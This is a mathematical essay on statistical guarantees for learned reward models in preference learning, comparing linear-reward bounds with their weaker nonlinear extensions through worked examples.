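# Nonlinear reward models in preference learning: what can be guaranteed, and under which conditions

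## What is proved when the reward is linear?

Preference learning trains a system on people's choices between alternatives rather than on scores or correct answers. Developers collect comparisons because people find it easier to compare two answers than to give one an absolute score. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. From many such choices, engineers fit a reward model, a function r(s, a) that scores response a to prompt s. They then train a policy to score well on it. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, and here it is the language model itself.

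The reward model is learned from a finite number of noisy choices, and policy training then looks for the responses it scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. Theorists have proved that, under stated conditions, n comparisons are enough to keep the harm from these errors below a certain amount. The best-known guarantees assume a linear reward, meaning a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and response, so that training only has to learn the weights. The reward models used in practice are neural networks, whose features usually change during training too. How much of the theory still applies to them depends on where the linear proof uses linearity, and the proof is short enough that we can see exactly where it does.

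### From choices to a reward

The usual link between choices and rewards is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that a person prefers response a1 to response a0 with probability

sigmoid(r(s, a1) − r(s, a0)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Mistakes are therefore possible under the model, but they become less likely as the gap grows.

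The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) is the reward, within a chosen class, that makes the observed choices most probable. Rafailov and colleagues frame fitting this reward as binary classification in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Each pair of responses contributes a loss of −log sigmoid(reward of the chosen response − reward of the rejected one), and training lowers the average loss. In a language model, the reward often comes from a small linear layer on top of the network's final hidden state, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes.

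Under the Bradley-Terry model, choice probabilities depend only on the difference between two rewards, so preference data cannot distinguish reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt. For example, if two answers to a prompt have rewards 2 and 1, rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same choice probabilities, and the shift can be different for another prompt. Such reward functions also have the same optimal policy, which *Direct Preference Optimization* states as a lemma, so the shift does not affect which responses to choose. It does matter for anything that uses the absolute level of the reward. In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) study policies that must guarantee a protected group some minimum expected reward. They point out that a shift per prompt leaves all preferences unchanged but can move the group's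 measured welfare above or below that minimum.

The comparisons may also leave some weights of a linear reward undetermined. If the two responses in every compared pair have the same value of some feature, such as length, the weight on that feature does not affect the likelihood, so it can take any value in the MLE.

### Three targets for a guarantee

Papers in this field bound different quantities. Some bound the parameter error, the distance between the learned weights and the true ones. Others bound the error in predicted reward differences, which is how far the learned reward gap between two responses is from the true gap on a typical pair. Users of the system care about the loss of true reward, which is how much worse the trained policy does than the best policy under people's actual reward function.

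A small error in the parameters gives a small error in the reward differences, as long as the reward does not change too steeply with its parameters. A small error in the differences does not guarantee a small error in the parameters, because quite different weights can produce the same differences on every pair in the data. Error is harder to control in the step from reward differences to policies. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently low expected error keeps the worst-case loss of the policy low, but also that a reward model can have low error on the data distribution and still produce a policy with a large loss. The main cause is that optimisation leads the policy to give responses unlike those that people compared.

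### The linear bound

Latham and Moharrami credit Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) with the first finite-sample guarantee for policies trained on an MLE reward in the linear setting. The reward is θ·φ(s, a), where φ(s, a) is a feature vector for prompt s and response a. Zhu et al. think of φ as a pretrained language model with its last layer removed. They keep φ fixed, so only the p weights in θ need to be fitted. In a footnote, they note that InstructGPT, the OpenAI system they use as their example, can train the features as well, and that they hold the features fixed for simplicity.

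Theory papers from 2026 still assume linear rewards. One example is *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which skips the preference step and takes the true rewards as given. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) defends the assumption on the ground that practitioners often freeze the pretrained network and train a light head on top. That fairly describes the fitted model, but it does not show that people's true reward is linear in the frozen features, a point Latham and Moharrami make about their own use of the assumption.

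The conditions are these. Feature vectors have length at most L. The weights lie in a ball of radius B, so no reward exceeds b0 = LB in size. The true weights θ₀ belong to the same ball, which is the assumption of realizability. Write x for the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in a pair, and Σ for the average over the n compared pairs of the outer product of x with itself. Σ is the covariance of feature differences: large in directions where the compared responses often differ, zero in directions where they never do. Let θ̂ be the MLE and e = θ̂ − θ₀ its error. Lemma 3.1, in squared form, says that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

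e·(Σ + λI)e ≤ C [ (p + log(1/δ)) / (gamma² n) + λB² ].

C is a universal constant. The small number λ keeps the matrix invertible even when the comparisons don't cover every direction, but it adds the last term. The constant gamma, 1/(2 + exp(2 b0) + exp(−2 b0)), is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the reward differences possible within the ball.

The printed lemma has LB in the exponents where this formula has 2LB. The proof needs 2LB because two feature vectors of length L can be 2L apart, and both the appendix and Latham and Moharrami's restatement use 2LB. At LB = 1, the printed version gives 0.197 and the correct one gives 0.105, so the correction multiplies the required data by about 3.5.

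For a linear reward, the error in the predicted reward difference on a pair is e·x, and the average of its square over the compared pairs is exactly e·Σe. A bound on e·Σe therefore bounds both the error in the parameters, in the directions the data measure, and the error in the predicted reward differences, on the pairs people compared.

For a hidden state with 4,096 coordinates, rewards between −1 and 1, and 170,000 comparisons (the size of the Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used), the bound on the mean squared error is about 2.2, even with C = 1 and λ negligible. This allows a typical error of about 1.5 on reward differences that can only range from −2 to 2. The guarantee holds but is weak at this sample size, mostly because of gamma, which shrinks exponentially as the allowed rewards grow.

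### Why the bound holds

The proof starts with the shape of the loss. Let ℓ(θ) be the average loss over the n pairs. Its second-derivative matrix is the average of sigmoid′(θ·x) times the outer product of x with itself. The slope sigmoid′ peaks at 1/4 when the two rewards are equal and falls off on both sides, but since θ·x cannot leave the interval from −2 b0 to 2 b0, the slope never drops below gamma. Hence the matrix is at least gamma Σ at every point of the ball, and the loss rises above its tangent plane at θ₀ by a definite amount:

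ℓ(θ̂) − ℓ(θ₀) − ∇ℓ(θ₀)·e ≥ (gamma/2) e·Σe.

This is strong convexity with constant gamma. (Zhu and colleagues leave out the factor 1/2, which only changes C.)

Linearity matters here in two ways. First, the second derivative of a linear reward is zero, so the reward's curvature adds nothing to the matrix, and the matrix does not depend on the labels. A nonlinear reward adds a term that can have either sign. Second, x does not depend on θ, so a single matrix Σ describes the curvature all the way from θ₀ to θ̂. For a neural network, x is replaced by a gradient that changes along the way.

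Next comes the noise. At the true weights, the gradient of the loss is minus the average of v x, where v is the observed label (1 or 0) minus its true probability. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and θ₀ is in the class, each v has mean zero and size at most 1, and the labels of different pairs are independent. So the gradient is an average of pure noise. The proof measures its squared size g² through the inverse of Σ + λI, which rescales every direction by how strongly the data vary along it. After the rescaling, each of the p directions contributes at most 1/n on average, and a standard concentration inequality for quadratic forms gives

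g² ≤ C₁ (p + log(1/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Linearity hardly enters this step. It needs the vectors x at the true parameter only, and a nonlinear reward would supply gradients in their place.

What remains is algebra. The MLE minimises the loss, so ℓ(θ̂) ≤ ℓ(θ₀), and the left side of the convexity inequality is at most −∇ℓ(θ₀)·e. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality this is at most g u, where u² = e·(Σ + λI)e is the quantity to bound. Two points in the ball lie at most 2B apart, so replacing Σ by Σ + λI costs at most 2 gamma λB², and

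(gamma/2) u² ≤ g u + 2 gamma λB².

The left side grows quadratically in u and the right side only linearly, so u cannot be large. Solving gives u ≤ 2g/gamma + 2B√λ, and squaring this and inserting the bound on g² yields the lemma. The lemma has gamma² in the denominator because g is divided by gamma before squaring. When the loss is flat, gamma is small, and a little noise can cause a large error. If the optimiser stops within ε of the minimum, the same steps still work with an extra ε.

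Labellers for InstructGPT ranked several responses at once, and OpenAI split each ranking of K responses into its K(K−1)/2 pairs. Zhu and colleagues show that the estimator built from these pairs satisfies a bound of the same form. Maximising the likelihood of the full ranking is more efficient as n grows, but their finite-sample bound for that method is worse by a factor of K⁴ inside the square root. They attribute this factor to loose analysis.

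### From the reward to a policy

The natural next step is to give each prompt the response with the highest estimated reward. The lemma does not guarantee that this greedy policy performs well, because it bounds the error averaged over compared pairs, and the highest estimate may belong to a response about which the comparisons provide almost no information.

Zhu and colleagues replace greed with pessimism. Let f² be the right side of the lemma. All weight vectors θ in the ball for which (θ − θ̂)·(Σ + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f² form a confidence set, and with probability 1 − δ the true weights lie in it. The pessimistic procedure values each policy by its expected reward under the least favourable θ in the set and picks the policy for which this value is highest. For a linear reward the calculation has a closed form. If φ_π is the average feature vector of the responses that policy π gives, the pessimistic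 value is

θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_π − v)‖,

that is, the estimated reward minus a penalty for being poorly measured. The vector v is a fixed reference point that the analyst may choose.

Theorem 3.2 then bounds the loss of true reward by 2f ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ_best − v)‖, where φ_best belongs to the best policy. When the true weights are in the confidence set, a policy's pessimistic value never exceeds its true value. The chosen policy's true value is therefore at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the best policy's pessimistic value. That, in turn, is below the best policy's true value by no more than 2f times the norm.

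The norm in the theorem is a concentrability coefficient, which measures how well the compared pairs cover the responses that the best policy would give. It is small when those responses differ from the reference point in directions in which many of the compared pairs also differ. The data need not cover bad policies. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so the pessimistic policy is guaranteed to perform nearly as well as, or better than, any policy that the data cover well.

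The reference point v is needed because rewards have no fixed level. Zhu and colleagues give an example with one prompt and two responses, whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so comparisons give information only about the second coordinate. With v = 0, the coefficient of the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, even though the first coordinate doesn't affect the choice between the responses. With v = (1, 0), the coefficient is at most 1. A sensible v is the average feature vector of some ordinary policy, because the coefficient then depends only on how well the data determine the difference between that policy and the best one.

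No method can do much better in general. For p > 6 and enough data, Zhu and colleagues construct a set of problems with coefficient at most Λ on which every method has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times Λ√(p/n). This is the same rate as the pessimistic bound. The rewards in these problems stay small, so the result does not show whether the dependence on gamma is necessary.

### Four responses, one of them never compared

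The proof of Theorem 3.9 includes an example, small enough to work by hand, that shows both how the greedy method fails and how the fix works. There is one prompt and four responses. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and weights are restricted to a ball of radius B = 2 and must sum to zero. People compare a1 with a2 in n − 1 pairs and a2 with a3 in one pair. Nobody compares a4, the best response.

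| Response | Features | True reward | Estimate for large n if a2 beats a3 | Coverage norm (v = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | about √n |
| a2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | √n |
| a3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | √(n/(n − 1)) |

In the single comparison, the true reward of a2 is 1 below that of a3, so a2 wins with probability sigmoid(−1), about 27%. If a2 wins, the likelihood always increases with the first weight, so the MLE of that weight is about 1.36, at the edge of the ball, while its true value is −1. The greedy policy then picks a1, whose true reward is 1.0 below that of a4.

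More data of the same kind does not fix this, because the other n − 1 comparisons only make the estimate of the second weight, near 0.1, more precise. Zhu and colleagues put the expected loss above 0.26 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.13, where the factor of 0.5 is a larger allowance than necessary for unlucky draws among the a1–a2 comparisons. The greedy policy chooses the wrong action whenever the estimated first weight is positive. After a win for a2, the estimate is positive unless more than four in five of the a1–a2 comparisons favour a1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.25 at every n.

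For the pessimistic policy, suppose C = 1, δ = 0.05, p = 2 (the third feature is always zero) and λ = 0. The slope of the sigmoid is at least 0.137 on the compared pairs, so f is about 16.4/√n. The penalty on a1 is f times √n, which is 16.4 for every n and ten times the largest reward possible within the ball. The policy never chooses a1 or a2. The penalty on a4 is close to 16.4/√n, so it shrinks as n grows. The policy chooses a3 until roughly 27,000 comparisons, with a loss of 0.1, and then switches to a4, with no loss.

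The design deliberately includes only one of the comparisons that matter, however many there are in total. If people compared a2 with a3 in a fixed share of the pairs, the greedy policy would recover as well. But n counts all comparisons, so a guarantee in terms of n alone would not reveal the problem.

In the a4 row, the data cover a response that nobody compared, because a4 differs from a3 exactly as a1 differs from a2, and a linear reward must value the same difference equally wherever it occurs. Without linearity, n − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 carry no information about a4 unless some other assumption relates a4 to a1 and a2.

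Zhu and colleagues connect the example to overoptimisation, in which a policy's true reward first rises and then falls as the policy trains against a learned reward. Gao and colleagues observed this in 2022. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that their pessimistic procedure may not be possible to implement directly when the reward is a neural network. Practitioners instead add a penalty proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and a reference policy, usually the model before RLHF. Zhu and colleagues see this as a rough substitute for pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover.

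The KL penalty may make pessimism unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts the penalty as part of the objective and proves that a policy that treats the MLE as correct comes within ε of the optimum using on the order of 1/ε comparisons, whereas the classical rate without the penalty is 1/ε². If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight 1/η, every policy that could be optimal gives each response a probability within a factor exp(η) of the reference policy's. None can therefore put all its probability on one badly measured response, as the unpenalised greedy policy does with a1. The result still requires the data to cover the optimal policy. The four-action data presumably don't, because the penalised optimum keeps some probability on a1 and a2, and only one comparison measures how those two rank against a3. A weaker penalty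 (larger η) also gives less protection, and the paper's regret bound for online learning under a general preference model contains the factor exp(η).

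## What changes when the reward is nonlinear in its parameters?

The linear proof works because the Hessian of the loss, its matrix of second derivatives, is at least gamma Σ everywhere in the ball. A short calculation shows how this matrix changes when the reward is any smooth function of its parameters, such as a neural network with smooth activations.

### The Hessian gains a second term

Take one compared pair. Let h(θ) = r(s, a1) − r(s, a0) be the reward difference under parameters θ, and let y be 1 if the person chose a1 and 0 otherwise. Whichever response the person chose, the derivative of the loss with respect to h is sigmoid(h) − y, the predicted probability that a1 wins minus the actual outcome. This number is the prediction residual. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss, (sigmoid(h) − y) ∇h, and differentiating once more gives the Hessian:

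sigmoid′(h) (∇h)(∇h)ᵀ + (sigmoid(h) − y) ∇²h.

The first term of the loss's Hessian is the one from the linear case, with the gradient ∇h in place of the feature difference x, and it never contributes negative curvature. The second term is the residual times ∇²h, the Hessian of the reward difference, which is zero when the reward is linear. For a neural network, ∇²h usually has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and the residual can have either sign. The second term can therefore subtract more curvature than the first adds, making the loss nonconvex.

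A reward with only two weights can make the loss nonconvex. Let the reward of a1 be the product θ₁θ₂, as in a network with one hidden unit and no activation function, and let the reward of a0 be 0. The true weights are (1, −1), so the true reward difference is −1 and people choose a1 about 27% of the time. At the origin, ∇h is zero, so the first term of the Hessian disappears. The average residual there is 0.50 − 0.27 = 0.23, and ∇²h has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the average Hessian has eigenvalues 0.23 and −0.23. The loss falls from the origin both toward (1, −1) and toward (−1, 1), which has the same product. With unlimited data, the average loss is 0.582 at both of these points and 0.693 at the origin, their midpoint, which is impossible for a convex function.

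The size of the new term depends on θ. The residual equals a systematic part, sigmoid(h(θ)) − sigmoid(h(θ₀)), minus the label noise v from the linear proof. At θ₀ only the noise remains, and because it has mean zero, the new term averages out over many pairs. At other values of θ, the systematic part remains no matter how many pairs there are.

### Three bounds on the reward

In an appendix, Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to rewards of this kind. Their Assumption A.1 requires three bounds, for every θ in the ball of radius B and for every prompt and response:

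- |r(s, a)| ≤ b0,
- ‖∇r(s, a)‖ ≤ b1,
- ‖∇²r(s, a)‖ ≤ b2.

The derivatives are with respect to the parameters, not the text. A linear reward satisfies the assumption with b0 = LB, b1 = L and b2 = 0.

The bound on the value rules out preferences that are nearly certain. Reward gaps cannot exceed 2 b0, so with b0 = 1 no response can beat another more than 88% of the time. Without this bound, the slope of the sigmoid could be arbitrarily close to zero, and gamma would be zero. The bound on the gradient rules out rewards that change sharply when the parameters change slightly. The bound on the Hessian rules out gradients that change quickly with the parameters. It also rules out kinks, so a network with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero, does not strictly satisfy it.

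### A bound that stops improving

Under these conditions Theorem A.2 says that for any λ > 0, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(e·(Σ + λI)e) ≤ C √[ (p + log(1/δ)) / (gamma² n) + (λ + b2/gamma + b1 b2 B) B² ].

As before, e is θ̂ − θ₀. Σ is now the gradient covariance, the average of (∇h)(∇h)ᵀ over compared pairs, with gradients taken at the true parameters θ₀. Setting b2 = 0 recovers the linear bound.

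The proof follows the linear one but loses curvature in two places. The residual is at most 1 in size and h is the difference of two rewards, so the new term can lower the curvature in any direction by at most 2 b2. The gradient ∇h also changes between θ₀ and θ, by at most 2 b2 times the distance, which is at most 4 b2 B. Since ∇h has length at most 2 b1, replacing the gradient at θ by the one at θ₀ costs at most another 16 gamma b1 b2 B. The Hessian of the average loss is therefore at least gamma Σ − cI, where

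c = 2 b2 + 16 gamma b1 b2 B.

(The printed proof has smaller constants in the second step, but C absorbs the difference.)

The noise step carries over, and the final algebra gives, leaving λ aside,

(gamma/2) e·Σe ≤ g u + (c/2) ‖e‖²,

where g is the rescaled size of the noise and u² is the quantity to bound. In the linear proof everything on the right shrank as n grew and λ was made small. Here the last term stays. Σ may be zero in some directions, so it gives no control over the full length of e, and the proof falls back on the fact that two points in the ball are at most 2B apart. It replaces ‖e‖² with 4B². Dividing by gamma then produces the two parts of the theorem that contain b2, and neither depends on n.

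Suppose B = 1, b1 = 1, b2 = 0.1 and λ is close to zero. This reward is only mildly nonlinear, because between any two points in the ball it differs from its tangent by at most half of b2 times the squared distance, which is at most 0.2. The error cannot exceed 4, because ∇h and e each have length at most 2. The table gives the limit of the bound as n goes to infinity, first with C = 1 and then with the constants from the steps above, which make the limit √(8 b2 B²/gamma + 64 b1 b2 B³).

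| b0 | Strongest possible preference | 1/gamma | Limit with C = 1 | Limit with explicit constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 9.5 | 1.03 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 98% | 57 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 47 | 133 |

With C = 1, the bound at b0 = 5 says nothing, since 47 is far above the largest error that can occur. The bound becomes empty already at b0 of about 2.5. With the explicit constants only the first row says anything at all, and it excludes just the top of the range. (A gradient of at most 1 lets the reward change by at most 1 between the centre of the ball and its edge. The last two rows therefore describe rewards that are nonzero at the centre, for instance because θ measures the change from an already trained model.)

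Making the reward closer to linear lowers the limit slowly, because the limit falls only with the square root of b2. In the first row, with C = 1, b2 would have to be below 0.001 to bring the limit down to 0.1. A smaller ball doesn't help much either, because it lowers the largest possible error in the same proportion as the limit.

For b0 = 1 and C = 1, the data-dependent part of the squared bound equals the fixed part at about 86 comparisons per trained parameter. Beyond that point, more data can improve the bound by at most a factor of √2. When a whole network is trained, current datasets provide far fewer comparisons per parameter than this. With a billion trained parameters and 170,000 comparisons, the data-dependent part by itself gives a bound of about 730, although the error cannot exceed 4. At that size, the theorem is uninformative mainly because of the data-dependent part, not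 the fixed part.

The theorem also provides less information about rewards than its linear counterpart, because e·Σe is now only a first-order approximation of the mean squared error in the predicted reward differences. On each pair, the error in the predicted difference can differ from its linear approximation by up to b2‖e‖², which is 0.4 in the example.

Zhu and colleagues say that this bound yields a pessimistic policy, as in the linear case. But Σ now contains gradients at θ₀, which the learner does not know, so the learner cannot compute the confidence set as it stands. The set also stops shrinking, however many comparisons are added. In the first row of the table, its radius never falls below 1.03 even with C = 1, so a response with a coverage norm of 1 would always lose about 1.03 from its estimated reward, on a scale from −1 to 1.

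Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the dependence on b2 does not vanish and leave open how to get a vanishing rate when b2 > 0. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the fixed term under additional conditions.

The same obstacle appears in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) places the same three bounds on the scores from which a neural policy computes its probabilities. It also allows each label to be flipped with a known probability ε below 1/2, and corrects the loss for these flips. In its error bound, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 5 at ε = 0.4, multiplies both the sampling error and the b2/gamma part of the fixed term. More data can make up for the larger sampling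 error but not for the larger fixed term. In the linear case, only the sampling error is multiplied. The paper states explicitly that the error will not vanish for neural policies. Its theorem about the policy's true reward covers only log-linear policies, for which b2 = 0, and it leaves the adaptation to neural policies undone.

### The true parameters still minimise the expected loss

Zhu and colleagues show that θ₀ minimises the expected loss (the average loss with unlimited data) for any reward function, linear or nonlinear.

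Consider one pair. Let P be the true probability that a1 wins and Q the probability that the model predicts. The expected loss on the pair is −P log Q − (1 − P) log(1 − Q), and adding and subtracting the entropy of P turns this into

H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the person's choice is, and it doesn't depend on θ. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero exactly when Q = P. At θ = θ₀ the model's probabilities are the true ones on every pair, so every KL term is zero and no other θ can give a lower expected loss. The argument requires the Bradley-Terry model and realizability, but not smoothness or convexity. It also applies to rankings of K responses split into pairs, because the paper's assumed ranking model gives each pair its Bradley-Terry probability. Pairs from the same ranking are not independent, but this doesn't change the expected loss.

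θ₀ need not be the only minimiser, because any θ that gives the same reward differences as θ₀ on all compared pairs has the same expected loss. For example, swapping two hidden units in a neural network, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the parameters but not the reward function. In the two-weight example, (1, −1) and (−1, 1) both minimise the expected loss.

That example also shows that no proof can remove the fixed term in Theorem A.2 using only coverage and the three bounds in Assumption A.1. The example satisfies the assumption on the ball of radius √2, with b0 = 1, b1 = √2 and b2 = 1. Reversing both signs never changes the likelihood, so the MLE may return either solution. If it returns the wrong one, e is (−2, 2), the gradient of h at θ₀ is (−1, 1), and the error in the theorem's norm is 4. The error stays close to 4 as n grows, even though the learned reward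 is almost perfect. The theorem's limit with C = 1 is 4.8. Better coverage would not help, because the comparisons already measure the only direction left free when the parameters must sum to zero, as Zhu and colleagues require. Both solutions satisfy that requirement. To make the error vanish, a proof must either add a condition that excludes the second solution or measure the error in the rewards instead.

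The expected-loss argument also gives no rate. The MLE minimises the loss on n comparisons rather than the expected loss, so the first step is to bound the difference between the two. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) does this by uniform convergence. Bounded rewards keep the loss on any pair below log(1 + exp(2 b0)), and for parametric models of bounded norm, the sample loss then approaches the expected loss at all parameters at once as n grows. The expected loss of the MLE therefore approaches the lowest value in the class. The distance from the MLE to θ₀ also depends on how flat the expected loss is around θ₀.

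Suppose that two responses are equally good and that the modelled reward difference between them, h, depends on a single parameter θ with true value 0. When h is small, the expected loss exceeds its minimum by about h²/8. If h = θ, an excess of 0.0001 allows an error of 0.028 in θ, and halving that error requires an excess 4 times smaller. If h = θ², the same excess allows an error of 0.17, and halving it requires an excess 16 times smaller. If h = θ³, the factor is 64. The true value is the unique minimiser of the expected loss in all three cases, so uniqueness alone does not determine how fast the parameter error falls as the excess loss shrinks.

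## When does the parameter error shrink to zero?

If the true parameter vector θ₀ is the only minimiser of the expected loss in a closed ball, the uniform convergence described above makes the maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) converge to θ₀. If the loss also curves upward in every direction at θ₀, meaning its Hessian there has only positive eigenvalues, the error falls like 1/√n and its distribution approaches a normal one. These conditions are classical and don't require a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues use this theory, citing van der Vaart's textbook, to compare the long-run precision of their estimators for linear rewards. The theory assumes that p stays fixed while n grows.

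### The extra term averages out near the truth

At θ₀ the residual is only label noise, so the average of the residual-times-Hessian term over n pairs shrinks like 1/√n. The rest of the loss's Hessian is the average of sigmoid′(h)(∇h)(∇h)ᵀ, which lies between γΣ and Σ/4. The classical curvature condition therefore requires the smallest eigenvalue κ of the gradient covariance Σ to be positive.

The proof of Theorem A.2 doesn't use this cancellation, because it bounds the residual by 1 even at θ₀. Near θ₀, the fixed term is therefore an artifact of the proof. Farther away, a second solution, like (−1, 1) in the two-weight example, can actually prevent the parameter error from shrinking to zero.

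Chen and colleagues simulated a reward with two weights and four possible responses, and averaged 100 runs. The size of the residual-times-Hessian term fell roughly like 1/√n. Their theorem turns this observation into a bound. (The paper's page header gives March 2025 as its date, but the journal's own record for Chen and colleagues gives 2026.)

### A quadratic inequality with two solutions

Chen and colleagues keep realizability, the ball of radius B and the bounds b0, b1 and b2. They also bound the reward's Hessian with respect to the parameters. Every entry is at most c1 in absolute value, and the gradient of every entry, also with respect to the parameters, has length at most c2. The c2 bound makes the Hessian Lipschitz, meaning that it changes at most in proportion to the change in the parameters. They also require κ > 0.

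The proof uses the Hessian of the loss at points between θ₀ and θ̂, and splits the term that can reduce curvature into its value at θ₀ and its change from that value. By Hoeffding's inequality, every entry at θ₀ is below c1 √(8 log(2p²/δ)/n) in absolute value with high probability. Each entry changes by at most b1c1 + 2c2 times the distance from θ₀. A p × p matrix whose entries are all below t in absolute value has spectral norm at most pt, so both bounds are multiplied by p. Replacing the gradients with those at θ₀ lowers the curvature bound by another 8 gamma b1 b2 times the distance. The total loss of curvature is therefore bounded by a term that shrinks as n grows plus terms proportional to the distance from θ₀.

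Since κ is positive we can set λ = 0, so u² = e·Σe, and the length of e is at most u/√κ. Inserting this and dividing by u gives

a2 u² − a1 u + a0 ≥ 0,

with

- a0 = √[(p + 2√(p log(2/δ)) + 2 log(2/δ))/n],
- a1 = gamma − (p c1/κ) √(8 log(2p²/δ)/n),
- a2 = (8 gamma b1 b2 + p b1 c1 + 2 p c2)/κ^(3/2).

(The printed proof drops the factor 1/2 from the second-order Taylor term. Restoring it doubles a0 and changes nothing else.)

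For large n, the inequality holds when u is below roughly a0/gamma and again when u is above roughly gamma/a2. The lower range shrinks like √(p/n). The upper range stays where it is, and nothing in the inequality excludes it. Theorem 1 excludes it by assumption: the ball must be so small that u cannot get that far. With λ = 0 and large n, the condition is

B < gamma/(4 a2 b1).

Under this condition, u is at most the smaller root of the quadratic, and the parameter error goes to zero. For a linear reward, a2 is zero, so the upper range disappears and any B works.

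### How small the ball has to be

When p = 84, κ = 0.1, gamma = 0.1, b1 = 1, and b2, c1 and c2 are each 0.01, the reward is nearly linear and the condition requires B to be below 0.00031. But κ cannot be as large as 0.1 here. The eigenvalues of Σ add up to the average squared length of ∇h, which is at most 4b1², so the smallest is at most 4b1²/p = 0.048. With κ = 0.048, B must be below about 0.0001.

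Any two parameter settings in such a ball give choice probabilities within about 0.01 percentage points of each other, so there is almost nothing left to learn. Even if all eigenvalues of Σ are equal, the theorem's bound becomes tighter than the one implied by the ball's size only after more than 4 trillion comparisons.

This restriction is partly due to slack in the proof. If we bound the change of the whole Hessian in spectral norm, again by 0.01 per unit distance, the factor of p disappears and the limit on B rises to about 0.007. Choice probabilities within the ball could then differ by up to 0.7 percentage points, which is still very little.

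One of the paper's simulations fails the condition. Its four responses have features (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the reward is θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₁θ₂x₁x₂, and the true weights are (1, −1.1). If all six pairs appear equally often, κ is about 0.31. The ball must have a radius of at least 1.49 to contain the true weights, but the theorem requires a radius below 0.0001.

The MLE still converges in this example. The reward gaps between the first response and the next two are θ₂ and θ₁ themselves, so the expected loss has a single minimum and κ is positive. By the classical argument, the MLE eventually comes close to θ₀. From then on, u is below the upper range, and the quadratic inequality gives the rate. A unique minimum can therefore replace the small ball, but we then don't know how many comparisons the MLE needs to come close to θ₀, because that depends on how much the expected loss rises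 away from θ₀.

### What a positive eigenvalue demands of the data

Σ is an average of n outer products, so its rank is at most n. If the number of parameters p exceeds the number of comparisons n, κ is zero regardless of which comparisons people make. For a network with 7 billion trained parameters and 170,000 comparisons, the data provide no curvature in more than 99.99% of the parameter directions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their bound guarantees nothing when κ = 0.

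Even when p is below n, the condition is stronger than that of the pessimistic guarantee of Zhu and colleagues, which requires coverage of only the best policy. A positive κ means that the comparisons measure every direction of the parameter space, including those that matter only for bad policies. Under this stronger condition, Theorem 3 bounds the greedy policy's loss of true reward by 2 b1 u/√κ, because the error in any estimated reward is at most b1 times the length of e.

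This bound shrinks only if κ does not shrink too fast as data accumulate. In the four-response example where greedy selection fails, only one of the n comparisons measures the first weight, so κ is 1/n even after we drop the third feature, which never varies. The factor 1/√κ then cancels the √n in the denominator of a0. The bound therefore stays constant, as it should, because the greedy policy's loss doesn't vanish either.

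Chen and colleagues go further and argue that error bounds, including the linear bound of Zhu and colleagues, become meaningless when κ = 0 because the error may grow without limit in the unmeasured directions. But both papers confine the parameters to a ball, so the length of e is at most 2B. Chen and colleagues also construct a case with κ = 0 in which pessimism fails because the best response depends on a feature that no comparison involves. No method could learn the value of that response from those data, and the concentrability coefficient of Zhu and colleagues is also unbounded in this case. In the earlier four-response example, κ is also zero because the third feature never varies, yet the pessimistic policy still finds the best response.

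Chen and colleagues' claim that their bound is tighter for linear rewards needs qualification, because the advantage disappears when λ is chosen suitably. They base the claim on the older bound's λB² term, which does not vanish when λ is fixed. But Zhu and colleagues had already remarked that λ can be zero when Σ is invertible, which is exactly the case κ > 0, and that otherwise λ can shrink like 1/n. With either choice, the older bound also goes to zero at the rate √(p/n).

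Chen and colleagues limit the complexity of the reward class through their assumptions, although they also say that they do not restrict it. If p parameters lie in a ball of radius B and the gradient is at most b1, then (1 + 2Bb1/t)^p functions are enough to approximate every reward in the class to within t. With p = 84, B = b1 = 1 and t = 0.01, the natural logarithm of this number is 445. The p in a0 comes from this complexity.

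### A bound at the learned parameters, and an experiment

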